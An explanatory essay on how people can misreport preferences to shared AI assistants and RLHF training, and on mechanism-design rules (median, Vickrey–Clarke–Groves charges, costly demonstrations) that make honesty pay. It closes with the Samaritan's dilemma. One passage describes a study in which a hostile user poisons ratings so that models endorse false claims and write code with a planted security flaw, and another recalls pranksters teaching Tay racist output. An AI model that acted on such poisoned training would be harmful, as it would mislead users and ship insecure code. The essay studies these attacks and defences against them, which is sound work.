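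Fickinger and colleagues tried a similar method on a five-by-six grid with a robot and two simulated people. The squares varied in three features, and each person demonstrated one path. The strategic person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0, and her score combined what she earned on her own path with what the robot later earned for her. She did best by demonstrating honestly when her partner's weights were 1, 0 and 0, but a misleading path served her better when they were 0, 0 and 1.

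The amount of conflict probably explains the difference. She valued what the first partner wanted almost as much as her own favourite, so she lost little by compromising, whereas what the second partner wanted was worthless to her. If conflict is the reason, people with similar tastes may have little reason to deceive a shared assistant, even without safeguards. But the test covered only two pairings in one small world, the partner was always honest, and the solver found only approximately best replies.

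The strategic person misleads the robot by acting as if she likes or dislikes something more than she does. Fickinger and colleagues see a similar problem in Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments by sending it a great many extreme messages.

### Exaggerating how much one cares

An assistant might try to avoid exaggeration by asking people only which option they like best. This can lose the information it needs most. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options, which could be tonight's film:

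| | Musical | Comedy | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The comedy is the best choice for the two people together but neither's favourite, so an assistant that knows only their favourites has no reason to consider it. Comparing every pair of options doesn't fully solve this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that two populations can produce identical comparisons even though the same decision would be much better for one than for the other.

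The assistant therefore needs to know how strongly people feel, and numbers for this have no natural unit. If Ada multiplied all her values by ten, she would still make the same choice in every situation, including choices between gambles, so her behaviour can't show whether her scale is "too big". But the total depends on her scale. With values of 6, 4 and 0, she gets the musical by 6 to 4.4.

A common remedy is to normalise everyone's values, for instance by rescaling them so that each person's add up to 1. Ada's tenfold exaggeration then has no effect, but she can still shift her values between the films. If she claims values of 1, 0 and 0, the totals become 1, 0.4 and 0.6, and the assistant picks the musical. Her true value for the chosen film rises from 0.4 to 0.6, while Ben's falls from 0.4 to 0.

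Ben can also exaggerate how much he values the western. The two films then tie at 1, and if the assistant tosses a coin, each person gets 0.3 on average, less than the 0.4 each would have got from the comedy. Neither does better by being honest alone, because if Ada reports honestly while Ben exaggerates, the western wins and she gets nothing.

Normalising also treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. Suppose Ada has a severe nut allergy and Ben slightly prefers almonds to raisins. If the assistant rescales both sets of values to add up to 1, Ben's preference can count for as much as Ada's health. Rescaling makes the assistant less dependent on people's reports of how strongly they feel, but it also removes some real differences in intensity.

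### Expensive tastes

In a 1981 essay on equality of welfare, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a harder case than the earlier ones, because nobody in it is pretending. A man called Louis lives in a society that keeps everybody equally well off, and he deliberately cultivates a taste that is expensive to satisfy. Once he has it, he really is worse off than the others unless he gets more than they do, so the society gives him more.

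Whether misreporting benefits someone depends on the assistant's goal. Suppose Ada and Ben share ten hours of an assistant's help each week, and h hours give either of them a welfare of √h. The assistant might equalise their welfare at the highest level it can, or it might maximise the sum. Under either goal, it starts by giving each person five hours, for a welfare of about 2.24 each. Now suppose Ben acquires a taste that needs four times as much help to produce the same welfare, or claims something false about himself while Ada stays honest.

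| What Ben does | Equalising: his hours | His real welfare | Maximising the sum: his hours | His real welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 2.24 | 5 | 2.24 |
| Acquires the expensive taste | 8 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Pretends to have the expensive taste | 8 | 2.83 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Pretends that help does him twice as much good as it does | 2 | 1.41 | 8 | 2.83 |

Ben can get more from the equaliser by seeming hard to please, and more from the assistant that maximises the sum by seeming to benefit enormously from every hour. Either lie would get him less from the other assistant, so a person who doesn't know which kind they are dealing with can't be sure which way to exaggerate.

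If Ben really acquires the expensive taste, the equaliser gives him three more hours, but he is still worse off by the assistant's own measure. He would do it only if the taste brought him something the assistant doesn't count, such as prestige or a life he thinks more worthwhile. The equaliser reduces his loss by making Ada worse off too. If he always got five hours, the new taste would lower his welfare by 1.12. Under the equaliser, it lowers his welfare and Ada's by 0.82 each. If the uncounted benefit is worth 1 to him, he will acquire the taste when Ada shares the loss but not when he bears it alone, so he can exploit the equaliser without reporting anything false.

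Dworkin used cases like this to argue against equalising welfare, and he preferred to give people equal resources. An assistant that maximises the sum also avoids subsidising Louis, but many people would find its reason harsh. If Ben needs four times as much help because of a back injury, the calculation is the same, and this assistant cuts him from five hours to two. The equaliser gives him extra help whether the cause is an injury or a taste, which most people would want for the injury but many would resent for the taste. To treat the two cases differently, an assistant would have to know why Ben needs so much help and whether he could have avoided it. Even a full history might not settle the matter, because people don't choose most of their tastes.

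### One rater among many

Chatbots already learn from many people at once. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones raters preferred. Some developers also use ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A rater who cares how the finished model behaves is in much the same position as Ada with the heating. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* gives an example in which one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0, the first rater lowers the average from 5 to 4.

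Raters who only rank answers can manipulate the result too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the standard way of fitting a model to pooled comparisons amounts to a *Borda count*, a voting rule in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) infers from this that raters can have a reason to misreport. Suppose two raters prefer four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and a third prefers them in the order B, A, C, D. If all three rank honestly, A gets 8 points and B gets 7. If the third rater puts A last, A falls to 6 points and B wins.

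*Algorithmic Impact* reaches a partly opposing result. In its model, standard RLHF is strategyproof if raters report only which of two answers they prefer, never make mistakes, and judge questions in training that resemble those in use. The trained system behaves on average as though it picked a rater at random for each question and followed that person's choice, so a false vote only lowers the rater's chance of getting the answer they want. The results seem to differ because raters have a reason to rank a rival answer falsely low when the system always gives the top-scoring answer, but not when it gives answers in proportion to the votes. Even the proportional system ignores how much people care, and in the worst case a minority with intense preferences can lose almost all the benefit available. The loss was limited in four sets of real human judgments, on subjects such as kidney allocation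 and chatbot answers.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that do measure intensity. Raters place weights on an answer's qualities. In one example, whose two qualities we can call brevity and warmth, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. A balanced answer contains half a unit of each, and a curt one contains three quarters of a unit of brevity and no warmth. With honest weights, the balanced answer wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, the balanced answer's total drops to 0.5 and the curt one wins with 0.75. The curt answer still wins, by 0.53 to 0.50, when both raters' weights are rescaled to the same length.

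Raters can similarly manipulate a method that puts the worst-off rater first. In another example, a rater claims that an answer she finds quite satisfactory is worth nothing to her. This makes her appear to be the worst off, so the method switches to the answer she likes better.

The harm to the others can be far larger than the liar's gain. In an example based on a construction by Kleine Buening and colleagues, ten raters each put a small weight, 0.1, on accuracy, and an eleventh cares only about seeing her home town mentioned. One answer is almost perfectly accurate. The other is full of puns, which nobody cares about, but mentions the town in passing, which is worth 0.01 to her. She claims to care only about puns, at the maximum permitted weight of 1. The method then picks the second answer, and the raters' combined welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01.

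Rescaling blocks this lie when there are at least three raters, because the ten honest weights become as large as hers. The example also relies on her knowing exactly which answers are available and what everyone else will report. It shows how bad the worst case is, but a typical rater would struggle to find such an opportunity.

Raters may also want influence for its own sake or for the pay that comes with it. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider platforms that ask people questions with checkable answers, such as whether a road is congested, and later give more weight to those who were right. In their example, a report within 0.2 of the truth gets a weight of 1, a report between 0.2 and 0.5 away gets half, and anything further off gets zero. A driver who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a weight of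 0.3 if he says so, but 0.6 if he says 80% or more. Hao and Duan prove that two common weighting schemes also reward dishonesty, one by favouring people who agree with the majority and the other by favouring those who overstate their confidence.

These results are all theoretical, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested what one hostile user could do to real models using only prompts and ratings. They trained small open models of about 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of them hostile. After training, the model endorsed a false claim about an invented animal on 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the method of attack, up from 5%. The questions had only two options, so 51% is about what guessing would produce. The model's general abilities hardly changed.

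When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions instead, the model mostly went back to what it had known before, both for invented facts and for fake financial news. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. The exception was computer code, where 60% of the model's solutions contained the security flaw the hostile user had promoted, with the original mix of ratings. The training method mattered too. Most tests used one that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Under a popular alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the model chose the false claim only about 11% of the time.

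Adding honest ratings gave little protection. In multiple-choice tests on fake financial news, the model picked the false headline 73% of the time when 100 hostile ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% with no hostile ratings. The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share of the total, so a large user base is less of a safeguard than it seems. A company might do better to limit how many ratings it accepts from each account, though people could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

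## Rules that make honest reports pay

Gibbard's theorems apply to people who may have any preferences, who pay nothing for the outcome they get, and who lose nothing by lying. If one of these conditions fails, an assistant can sometimes find a rule under which everyone does best by telling the truth. Economists call the search for such rules mechanism design.

### Taking the middle report

Ada, Ben and Carol's ideal temperatures are 18, 19 and 23 degrees. When the assistant averaged their answers, they all adjusted what they said, and the room ended up at 19 degrees. If the assistant instead sets the heating to the median, the middle answer, the room is again at 19 degrees, but nobody has a reason to lie.

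Ada wants a colder room, but any number she names below 19 leaves Ben's answer in the middle, and any number above 19 makes the room warmer. Likewise, Carol can't make the room warmer, and Ben already has his ideal. The argument works whenever preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one ideal and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction, as the flatmates do. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who use a median to train language models, trace the idea to a 1980 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin.

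The flatmates' total loss at the median, 19 degrees, is 1 + 0 + 16 = 17, compared with 14 at the best temperature, 20. The size of this difference depends on how quickly discomfort grows with distance from a person's ideal. If discomfort grew in proportion to the distance, the median would be the best choice, with a total loss of 5 compared with 6 at 20 degrees. If it grows with the square of the distance, as it does here, the total loss at the median is at most double the loss at the best temperature, however many people share the heating. The loss nearly doubles when slightly more than half of a large group want one temperature and the rest all want another.

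A designer can also add fixed votes. If the landlord pays for the gas and gets two votes for 17 degrees, the middle of 17, 17, 18, 19 and 23 is 18, and the flatmates still gain nothing by lying. If Carol instead had three votes because of a medical condition, the room would be set to 23. Her number of votes can't depend on the temperature she names.

The median rule can reward a false report when someone's preferences have two peaks. Suppose Ada sleeps best at 17 degrees under a thick duvet, almost as well at 23 without one, and badly at anything in between. If the other two name 19 and 23, her honest answer of 17 sets the room to 19, while answering 23 sets it to 23, which she prefers. Fickinger and colleagues reject this way around Gibbard's theorem for robots that learn from demonstrations, because people's preferences in real tasks often have several peaks. The rule also needs options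 that lie along a scale, so it can't choose from an unordered list of films.

### Charging people for what they cost others

Ada and Ben both want the same hour of an assistant's help. It is worth 6 euros to her and 4 to him. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the assistant asks each of them what the hour is worth and chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each person the amount the others lose because that person takes part. Ada gets the hour and pays 4 euros, because Ben would have got it if she hadn't taken part. She comes out 2 euros ahead, and Ben pays nothing.

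Her own answer decides whether she gets the hour but doesn't affect the price. If she said 100, she would still pay 4. If she said 3, she would lose the hour, even though she could have had it for less than it was worth to her. Ben could win by saying 7, but he would then pay 6 euros for something worth 4 to him.

The rule also works for shared decisions. Suppose each unit of discomfort in the heating example is worth a euro. Without Ada, the assistant would choose 21 degrees, and Ben and Carol would lose 8 between them. With her, it chooses 20 and they lose 10, so she pays the difference of 2 euros. By the same calculation, Ben pays 0.50 and Carol pays 4.50. The room is at its best temperature, but if the payments leave the flat, the flatmates lose 14 in discomfort and 7 in payments. That total of 21 is more than the 17 they would lose under the median.

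They can't divide the money equally, because each of them would then have a reason to influence the total. A refund keeps honesty worthwhile only if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own answer. In this example, they can return all the money by giving each person one sixth of the squared difference between the other two people's ideals, which is 2.67 euros for Ada, 4.17 for Ben and 0.17 for Carol. This depends on discomfort growing with the square of the distance from a person's ideal. For the single hour of help, no refund that is independent of the recipient's answer can always return the full payment. If Ada's 4 euros went to Ben, for example, he would report a value of 5.90 euros in order to receive that amount.

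Two people who lie together can defeat the rule. Suppose a western is worth 1 euro each to Ada and Ben, and a musical is worth 10 euros to Carol. If Ada and Ben both claim 100, the western wins, and neither pays because the other's claim alone would have been enough. The median is safer against joint lies. To bring the room below 19 degrees, at least one person who is content at 19 or wants it warmer would have to ask for a lower temperature, and that person would be worse off.

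A more basic objection is that willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need. Suppose Ada has ten times as much to spend as Ben. With logarithmic utility, an extra euro does her a tenth of the good it does him, so her 6 euros represent as much welfare as 60 cents of his. The rule gives Ada the hour even though both told the truth and it would do Ben more than six times as much good. Fickinger and colleagues raise the same difficulty about voting schemes in which people pay to express how strongly they feel. An assistant could correct for wealth, but then people would have a reason to hide it. It could also give everyone the same number of credits each month. But credits only restrain people who expect to need them later, so a flatmate who is moving out tomorrow would bid all of hers even on something she barely wants.

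The wealth objection is weaker when the claimants are organisations with similar budgets. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports its size and how much it values different answers. The company then looks for the model that maximises total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without charges, a group that places some value on every answer, but not equal value on all of them, can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite answer.

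Sun and colleagues extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge to include the training penalty, and prove that honesty is best for every group and that no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. If each measured preference value is off by at most ε, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by lying. For the common training penalties they examine, any other charge that keeps groups honest differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

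The main practical difficulty is computing power. To work out a group's charge, the company must know what the model would have become without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company could compare the final model with versions it saved during training, which needs no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It could also stop each extra run early, which keeps the guarantee but may require the company to pay some groups.

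They tested the charges on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using two invented groups. In one test, the first group cared about harmlessness and the second about humour. A group could overstate its size or play down what the other group wanted. Either lie produced a model the group liked better, but raised its charge by more than the benefit, so honesty was the best choice in every setting. The groups were formulas, so the test confirms the arithmetic on a real model but doesn't show that hospital managers would understand the rule and report honestly.

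### Living with what you demonstrate

Lying can also be expensive without any payment. If Ada has to eat whatever she claims to like, she has a reason to be truthful about it. Fickinger and colleagues call a way of learning preferences "collegial" if people get enough of their reward from their own actions. In their model, person i chooses a demonstration τᵢ to maximise

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))].

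The first term is what the demonstration itself is worth to her. In the second term, g is what the robot does after seeing her demonstration and everyone else's (τ₋ᵢ), and E averages over chance. The weight β measures how much she cares about the direct consequences of her demonstration compared with what the robot does later. If she only types a number into an app, β is zero.

Suppose rewards are whole numbers no greater than M. Fickinger and colleagues state that if β is greater than M, each person has a best demonstration, whatever the others do. This is easiest to see in a task with a single step. A person who gives a demonstration that isn't her best loses at least one unit of reward, which counts β times, and she can gain at most M from the robot. In a longer task where rewards add up, the robot's behaviour could be worth up to M at every step, so the same reasoning would require β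 to exceed M times the number of steps. If two demonstrations are equally good for her, she can still choose between them based on how they will affect the robot.

This condition is hard to meet, because people usually teach a robot so that it will do far more work than the lesson took. With whole-number rewards from 0 to 10, living with the outcome of her demonstration has to matter to her more than ten times as much as everything the robot does afterwards. When rewards needn't be whole numbers, β must exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. A smaller gap requires a larger β because someone who barely prefers one option to another loses little by demonstrating the wrong one. If the gap is 0.1 and M is 10, β has to be above 100.

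Smaller weights still help. In the earlier dinner vote, where the other two chose curry and pizza, a woman who liked sushi best gained by voting for curry if it was worth more than a third to her. Now suppose she also has to eat a separate meal of whatever she votes for, and that meal counts as much as the shared one (β = 1). If she values sushi at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and pizza at 0.1, an honest vote gives her 0.5 from her own meal and an average of 0.33 from the three-way tie, or 0.83 in total. A vote for curry gives her 0.4 from each meal, or 0.80 in total, so she votes honestly. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible values open to manipulation falls from one third to one ninth. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β) for any weight β, which is about 1.6% when β is 10 and never reaches zero.

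In their grid-world simulation with two people, the strategic person became honest only when β rose above about 100, and the two people's combined welfare then increased significantly. They also think that Tay, the chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist comments, would have avoided this if it had learnt from people's work accounts, where people have more to lose by writing profanities than in an anonymous feed. However, few people would want a chatbot to read their work messages, and what they write to colleagues is a poor guide to what they want at home.

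### Taking turns at the controls

In the other 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues study a version in which the robot either picks an option itself in each round or lets one of the people pick. The result affects everyone. The robot sees what people choose but not how much they enjoy it. Computer scientists call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, after slot machines.

If people take enough turns before the robot takes over, they lose more by repeatedly choosing something other than their favourite than they could gain by misleading the robot. Suppose nobody's favourite is worth more than C, and everyone's favourite beats their second choice by more than ε or ties with it exactly. Honesty is then best if each person gets more than 2C/ε turns before the robot adopts the option that most people chose most often. With C = 1 and ε = 0.1, this means at least 21 turns each. Three flatmates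 would have to take turns choosing dinner for 63 nights before the robot could choose a single dinner based on honest information. For the robot to choose many dinners, they would need proportionally more turns.

This robot also learns only what each person likes best, so it can overlook a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues propose a second procedure, in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Since the robot may stop at any time and people prefer good things sooner, they have a reason to choose options in their true order of preference. The robot gives an option one point each time someone ranks it first, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. Half the time, it completes everyone's ranking and then picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its points. Otherwise, it stops early and picks at random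 with equal probability for every option.

They prove that with m options, the best possible welfare is at most on the order of √(m log m) times what this procedure achieves. That guarantee is weak for long lists, and the procedure isn't impressive for short ones either. In the earlier film example, where the comedy was the best compromise between Ada's musical and Ben's western, the procedure would choose the comedy about 30% of the time, slightly less often than a random pick from the three films would.

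### Training a model on raters with an agenda

Most people who rate a chatbot's answers pay nothing and never live with the consequences of a particular rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues looked for a training method that stays reliable under these conditions. They first proved that if k raters may have any preferences, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare.

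For example, suppose ten raters each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to each of them. A method that follows one rater, fixed or picked at random, gets a total of 1, while the compromise would give 9.9.

To do better, they restrict what the model can do. They assume that the designer can adjust each quality of the answers separately, for instance making them funnier without making them less accurate. The method then has three steps:

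1. It estimates from each rater's comparisons how much weight that rater puts on each quality.
2. For each quality, it takes the median of the raters' weights.
3. It allows for error in the estimates, and picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margin of error.

Because the qualities are independent, the best model has as much of a quality as possible if the median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. In effect, the raters decide by majority vote whether the model should have more or less of each quality. If the method estimated their weights without error, a rater who exaggerated would gain nothing, and one who claimed to dislike a quality she liked could only move the model away from what she wanted.

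In practice the method has to estimate the weights, and errors leave some room for manipulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater's gain from manipulation is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this bound. The comparisons also have to cover everything the model might be led to do, including things no honest rater would want, because a liar might aim for any of them. Raters may still exaggerate in the direction they really favour, but this does no harm and makes the method less likely to mistake a like for a dislike.

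Leaving out constants and the quality of the comparisons, the bound on lost welfare is of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding raters reduces the first term, which comes from using a median instead of an average, but increases the second, which comes from estimation errors. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from increasing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

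The first term also depends on the median approaching the average in a large group, which happens when opinions are spread evenly around their centre. Suppose 60% of raters slightly like jokes, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% hate them, with a weight of −1. The median is 0.1 and the average is −0.34, so the method fills the answers with jokes that do more harm than good, and adding more raters with the same mix of views won't help. The assumption that qualities are independent can also fail, as in the earlier example of a balanced answer and a curt one, where more brevity meant less warmth. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs but no test on a real model.

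*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) takes a similar idea further and holds a separate vote on each question the model will face. When a question has two possible answers, any voting rule works if an extra vote for an answer never makes it less likely and an answer that gets every vote always wins. One such rule picks a rater at random for each question and uses that rater's answer. The designer doesn't need to run a lottery, because a single trained model can produce the same average results, or come as close as the designer likes, by giving each answer with the right probability.

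The paper also uses real choices to estimate how much welfare the random-rater rule loses. It measures welfare by how much better people do than if the choice between the two options had been made by coin flip. The second column shows the majority's average lead, which is the gap between the shares of people on each side.

| Choices | Average lead of the majority | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
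| Which chatbot answer is better | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in a crash | 41 points | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. In the chatbot dataset, where 2,387 people compared answers, the rule left some of them worse off than a coin toss would have, but so did ordinary training and even the model with the highest total welfare. Nobody in these datasets had a reason to lie, so the figures measure the loss from the rule but not how much lying it would prevent.

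When raters aren't perfectly consistent, ordinary training no longer guarantees that honesty serves them best, because the training responds to how often they choose each answer. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a rater gains by choosing more decisively than she feels. If she would honestly pick the first of two similar answers 70% of the time, she does better by picking it every time.

### What each rule needs and costs

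| Rule | What the assistant must know | Welfare given up |
|---|---|---|
| Median report | Each person's ideal, and that everyone has only one peak | None if discomfort is proportional to distance; up to a doubling of the loss if it grows with the square |
| Payments | What every option is worth to each person in money | None in money terms if refunds return the payments; possibly a great deal if wealth differs |
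| Costly demonstrations | What people do when they bear the consequences, and that these matter enough to them | A long period of acting separately or taking turns, and compromises that are nobody's favourite |
| Median-based training | Each rater's weights, from many comparisons, and that qualities vary independently | Little with enough raters and comparisons, unless a minority feels much more strongly |
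| Following a random rater | Which of two answers each rater prefers | 16% to 42% in four sets of real choices |

Of these rules, only payments take full account of how strongly people feel, and they discourage exaggeration by charging people for their influence. The others mostly prevent exaggeration by ignoring strength of feeling, so they work best where people have similar amounts at stake. The median therefore suits a thermostat, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to stock almonds in a kitchen shared with someone who has a nut allergy.

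An assistant may be able to divide its time well enough without asking people what they need. If Ada and Ben each get five of its ten hours whatever they say, neither can gain by lying. Suppose welfare follows the square-root formula from the earlier example, and each hour really does Ben twice as much good as it does Ada. The best division would give Ben eight hours and Ada two, for a total welfare of 7.07. An equal split gives 6.71, about 5% less.

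## Doing less in order to be helped more: the Samaritan's dilemma

A nephew who lives off his aunt may tell her the exact truth about his earnings. They are low because he works one afternoon a week, and he works so little because she makes up the difference. Rules that reward honest reports therefore don't help her.

This problem takes its name from *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay by the economist James Buchanan that the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. Buchanan described an active and a passive version, which differ in what the helper wants.

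### Buchanan's two games

In both versions, a Samaritan either helps or refuses, and a beneficiary works more or less. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* gives Buchanan's ranking of the outcomes in the active version, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Samaritan's rank first in each pair.

| Active version | Beneficiary works more | Beneficiary works less |
|---|---|---|
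| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the aunt is the Samaritan, she does better by helping, whether her nephew works more or less. He can see this, and as long as she helps, he prefers to work less. They end up with his favourite of the four outcomes and her second favourite.

Going first doesn't help her. If she refuses before he decides, he works more, but she gets only 2. She would like to tell him that she will help only if he works, so that he would get 3 by working and 1 by staying in bed. But if he stayed in bed anyway, she would get 1 by refusing and 3 by helping, so she would help. In *To Help or not to Help*, Schmidtchen calls the dilemma basically a problem of time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

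In the passive version, the aunt would rather keep her money if her nephew can support himself, and she helps only if he is working less. He works more if she refuses and less if she helps. These made-up ranks fit that description:

| Passive version | Beneficiary works more | Beneficiary works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria. In one he supports himself and she keeps her money, and in the other he works less and she helps support him. Whoever moves first can choose between them. If she gives her money to a cats' home before he decides, he goes to work, but if he quits his job before she decides, she supports him.

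In the active version, it isn't obvious why the aunt should mind that he works less. According to an article on the economics website ProMarket, Buchanan's Samaritan helps in order to change the recipient's behaviour, and gets no satisfaction from giving or from seeing him better off. She is unhappy if she helps and he makes no effort, but she also suffers if she refuses and watches him go hungry. Buchanan thought people should bear the pain of refusing for the sake of the future, which he called strategic courage, and he complained that they had become too soft to do it.

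Later work suggests that kindness alone doesn't create this conflict. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to Buchanan's model and finds that altruism explains the dilemma only if the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing in return. In *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective*, Marciano (2022) finds that when the Samaritan is altruistic enough, the players do end up in the situation Buchanan worried about. But he concludes that this isn't a dilemma, because neither player could be better off without the other being worse off.

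An assistant that cares only about what the nephew wants now ranks the four outcomes exactly as he does, so helping him while he works less is the best outcome for both.

### How much less he works

Buchanan's games allow only two levels of effort. Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, models the passive version with continuous choices, which shows how the incentive works.

The aunt gives her nephew y, and he does an amount of work x. As before, she maximises W(U₀, U₁), where her own payoff U₀ is −y and his is U₁(y, x). W₀ and W₁ are the rates at which W rises with U₀ and U₁. Dijkstra assumes that for any gift, some amount of work suits the nephew best, and that the more he earns, the less an extra euro from his aunt is worth to him (∂²U₁/∂y∂x < 0).

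If the aunt controlled both choices, she would set

W₀ = W₁ ∂U₁/∂y  and  ∂U₁/∂x = 0.

The first condition means that the last euro she gives is worth as much to her as the last euro she keeps. The second means that her nephew works until working a little more would no longer benefit him if her gift stayed the same.

If she gives first, the nephew can no longer affect the gift, so he chooses the x at which ∂U₁/∂x = 0. That is the x she wanted, so she gets her first best. The two agree on x because his effort affects nobody's payoff but his own.

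Now suppose he works first and she gives afterwards. He takes her response into account, so he stops where

∂U₁/∂x + (∂U₁/∂y)(dy/dx) = 0.

To find dy/dx, Dijkstra differentiates the aunt's condition for y. At her preferred level of effort, this gives

dy/dx = W₁ (∂²U₁/∂y∂x) / D,

where D is positive because her choice of gift is a maximum. The numerator is negative, so the gift shrinks as he works more. If he were working as much as she would like, he could therefore gain by working a little less.

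Suppose, as an invented example with money in thousands of euros a month, that the nephew's payoff is U₁ = ln(x + y) − x²/2, where x is what he earns, y is what his aunt gives him, and x²/2 is the disutility of his effort. The aunt maximises −y + 2U₁, so she gives until he has 2,000 euros. In her first best, he earns 500 and she gives 1,500. But if he moves first, every euro he earns reduces her gift by a euro, so he earns nothing and she gives the full 2,000. This is exploitation because his payoff rises by 0.125 while her objective falls by 0.25.

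The nephew faces the equivalent of a 100% tax because giving up each euro hurts his aunt equally, however much she has already given. A donor who finds each further euro harder to give up cuts the gift by less than the recipient's extra earnings. In the earlier example from Barczyk and Kredler, a parent with 90 gave 10 to a child with 30, who ended up with 40. If the child had earned 3 more, the parent would have given 8 and the child would have ended up with 41. The child keeps a third of any extra earnings, and the parent keeps the rest by giving less.

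The derivation also depends on the type of help. Sescon imagines a farming family that works four hours a day and doesn't grow quite enough to eat. If a charity gives them just enough food to cover the shortfall, they still work four hours. If it gives them more, they might cut back to two. But if they have unused land and the charity gives them a small tractor and some training, they might work eight. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only where help substitutes for effort, as the extra food does. In data on Philippine households, Sescon finds that gifts and remittances generally substitute for work, but complement it among the people who work hardest.

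### Spending now and asking later

A beneficiary can also become needy by failing to save. In a one-period model by the economist Gary Becker, a parent's altruism leads selfish relatives to act efficiently. *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) adds a second period. Bruce and Waldman explain in a 1986 working paper with the same title that children may then spend too much early on, because this increases what their parents give them later.

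In a made-up case with two years and no interest, a parent receives 50 each year and can't save, while her child has 66 to spread over both years. Each gets utility equal to the logarithm of what they spend, and the parent counts the child's utility half as much as her own. In the second year she will help if the child has less than 25, giving enough to bring the child up to a third of their combined money.

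A child who expected no help would spend 33 a year, and the parent would then not want to give anything. But the child can do better by spending 58 in the first year and keeping only 8, because the parent then gives 11.3. That leaves the child with 19.3 and the parent with 38.7.

This wastes money as well as moving it from parent to child. If the parent could promise the same 11.3 whatever the child did, the child would spend about 38.7 in each year. That is much better than 58 followed by 19.3, and it costs the parent no more. But to spend evenly, the child would have to save 27.3. A parent who saw those savings would no longer want to give anything, so the child has good reason not to rely on the promise.

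### Two families with the same money

In the example, the child moves first and the parent responds. Lindbeck and Weibull studied how a donor and a beneficiary influence each other over time, and the "fait accompli" in their title fits an empty savings account. Barczyk and Kredler explain that Lindbeck and Weibull's model can have more than one equilibrium if parent and child decide how much to save at the same time.

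Suppose the child has 72, and the parent can now save as well, so that she can divide her 100 between the two years as she likes. The other details stay the same. There are two equilibria:

| | Child saves | Parent saves | Gift in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Virtuous" | 36 | 50 | 0 |
| "Rotten" | 7.5 | 57 | 14 |

The child does better by saving enough to be independent if the parent has saved 50, but by spending most of the money and relying on her if she has saved 57. The parent saves the extra 7 because she expects the child to need help, and the extra savings help make that expectation come true. Two families with identical incomes and feelings could therefore end up in different equilibria.

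Barczyk and Kredler show that a parent who moves first can sometimes push the child towards independence. In the earlier example, the child has 66 and the parent can't save. If the parent gives 3 in the first year, the child has 69, which is just enough to make independence the better choice. The child then spends 34.5 a year and needs no help in the second. The parent gives 3 instead of 11.3, and the gift makes the child spend *less* in the first year, 34.5 instead of 58.

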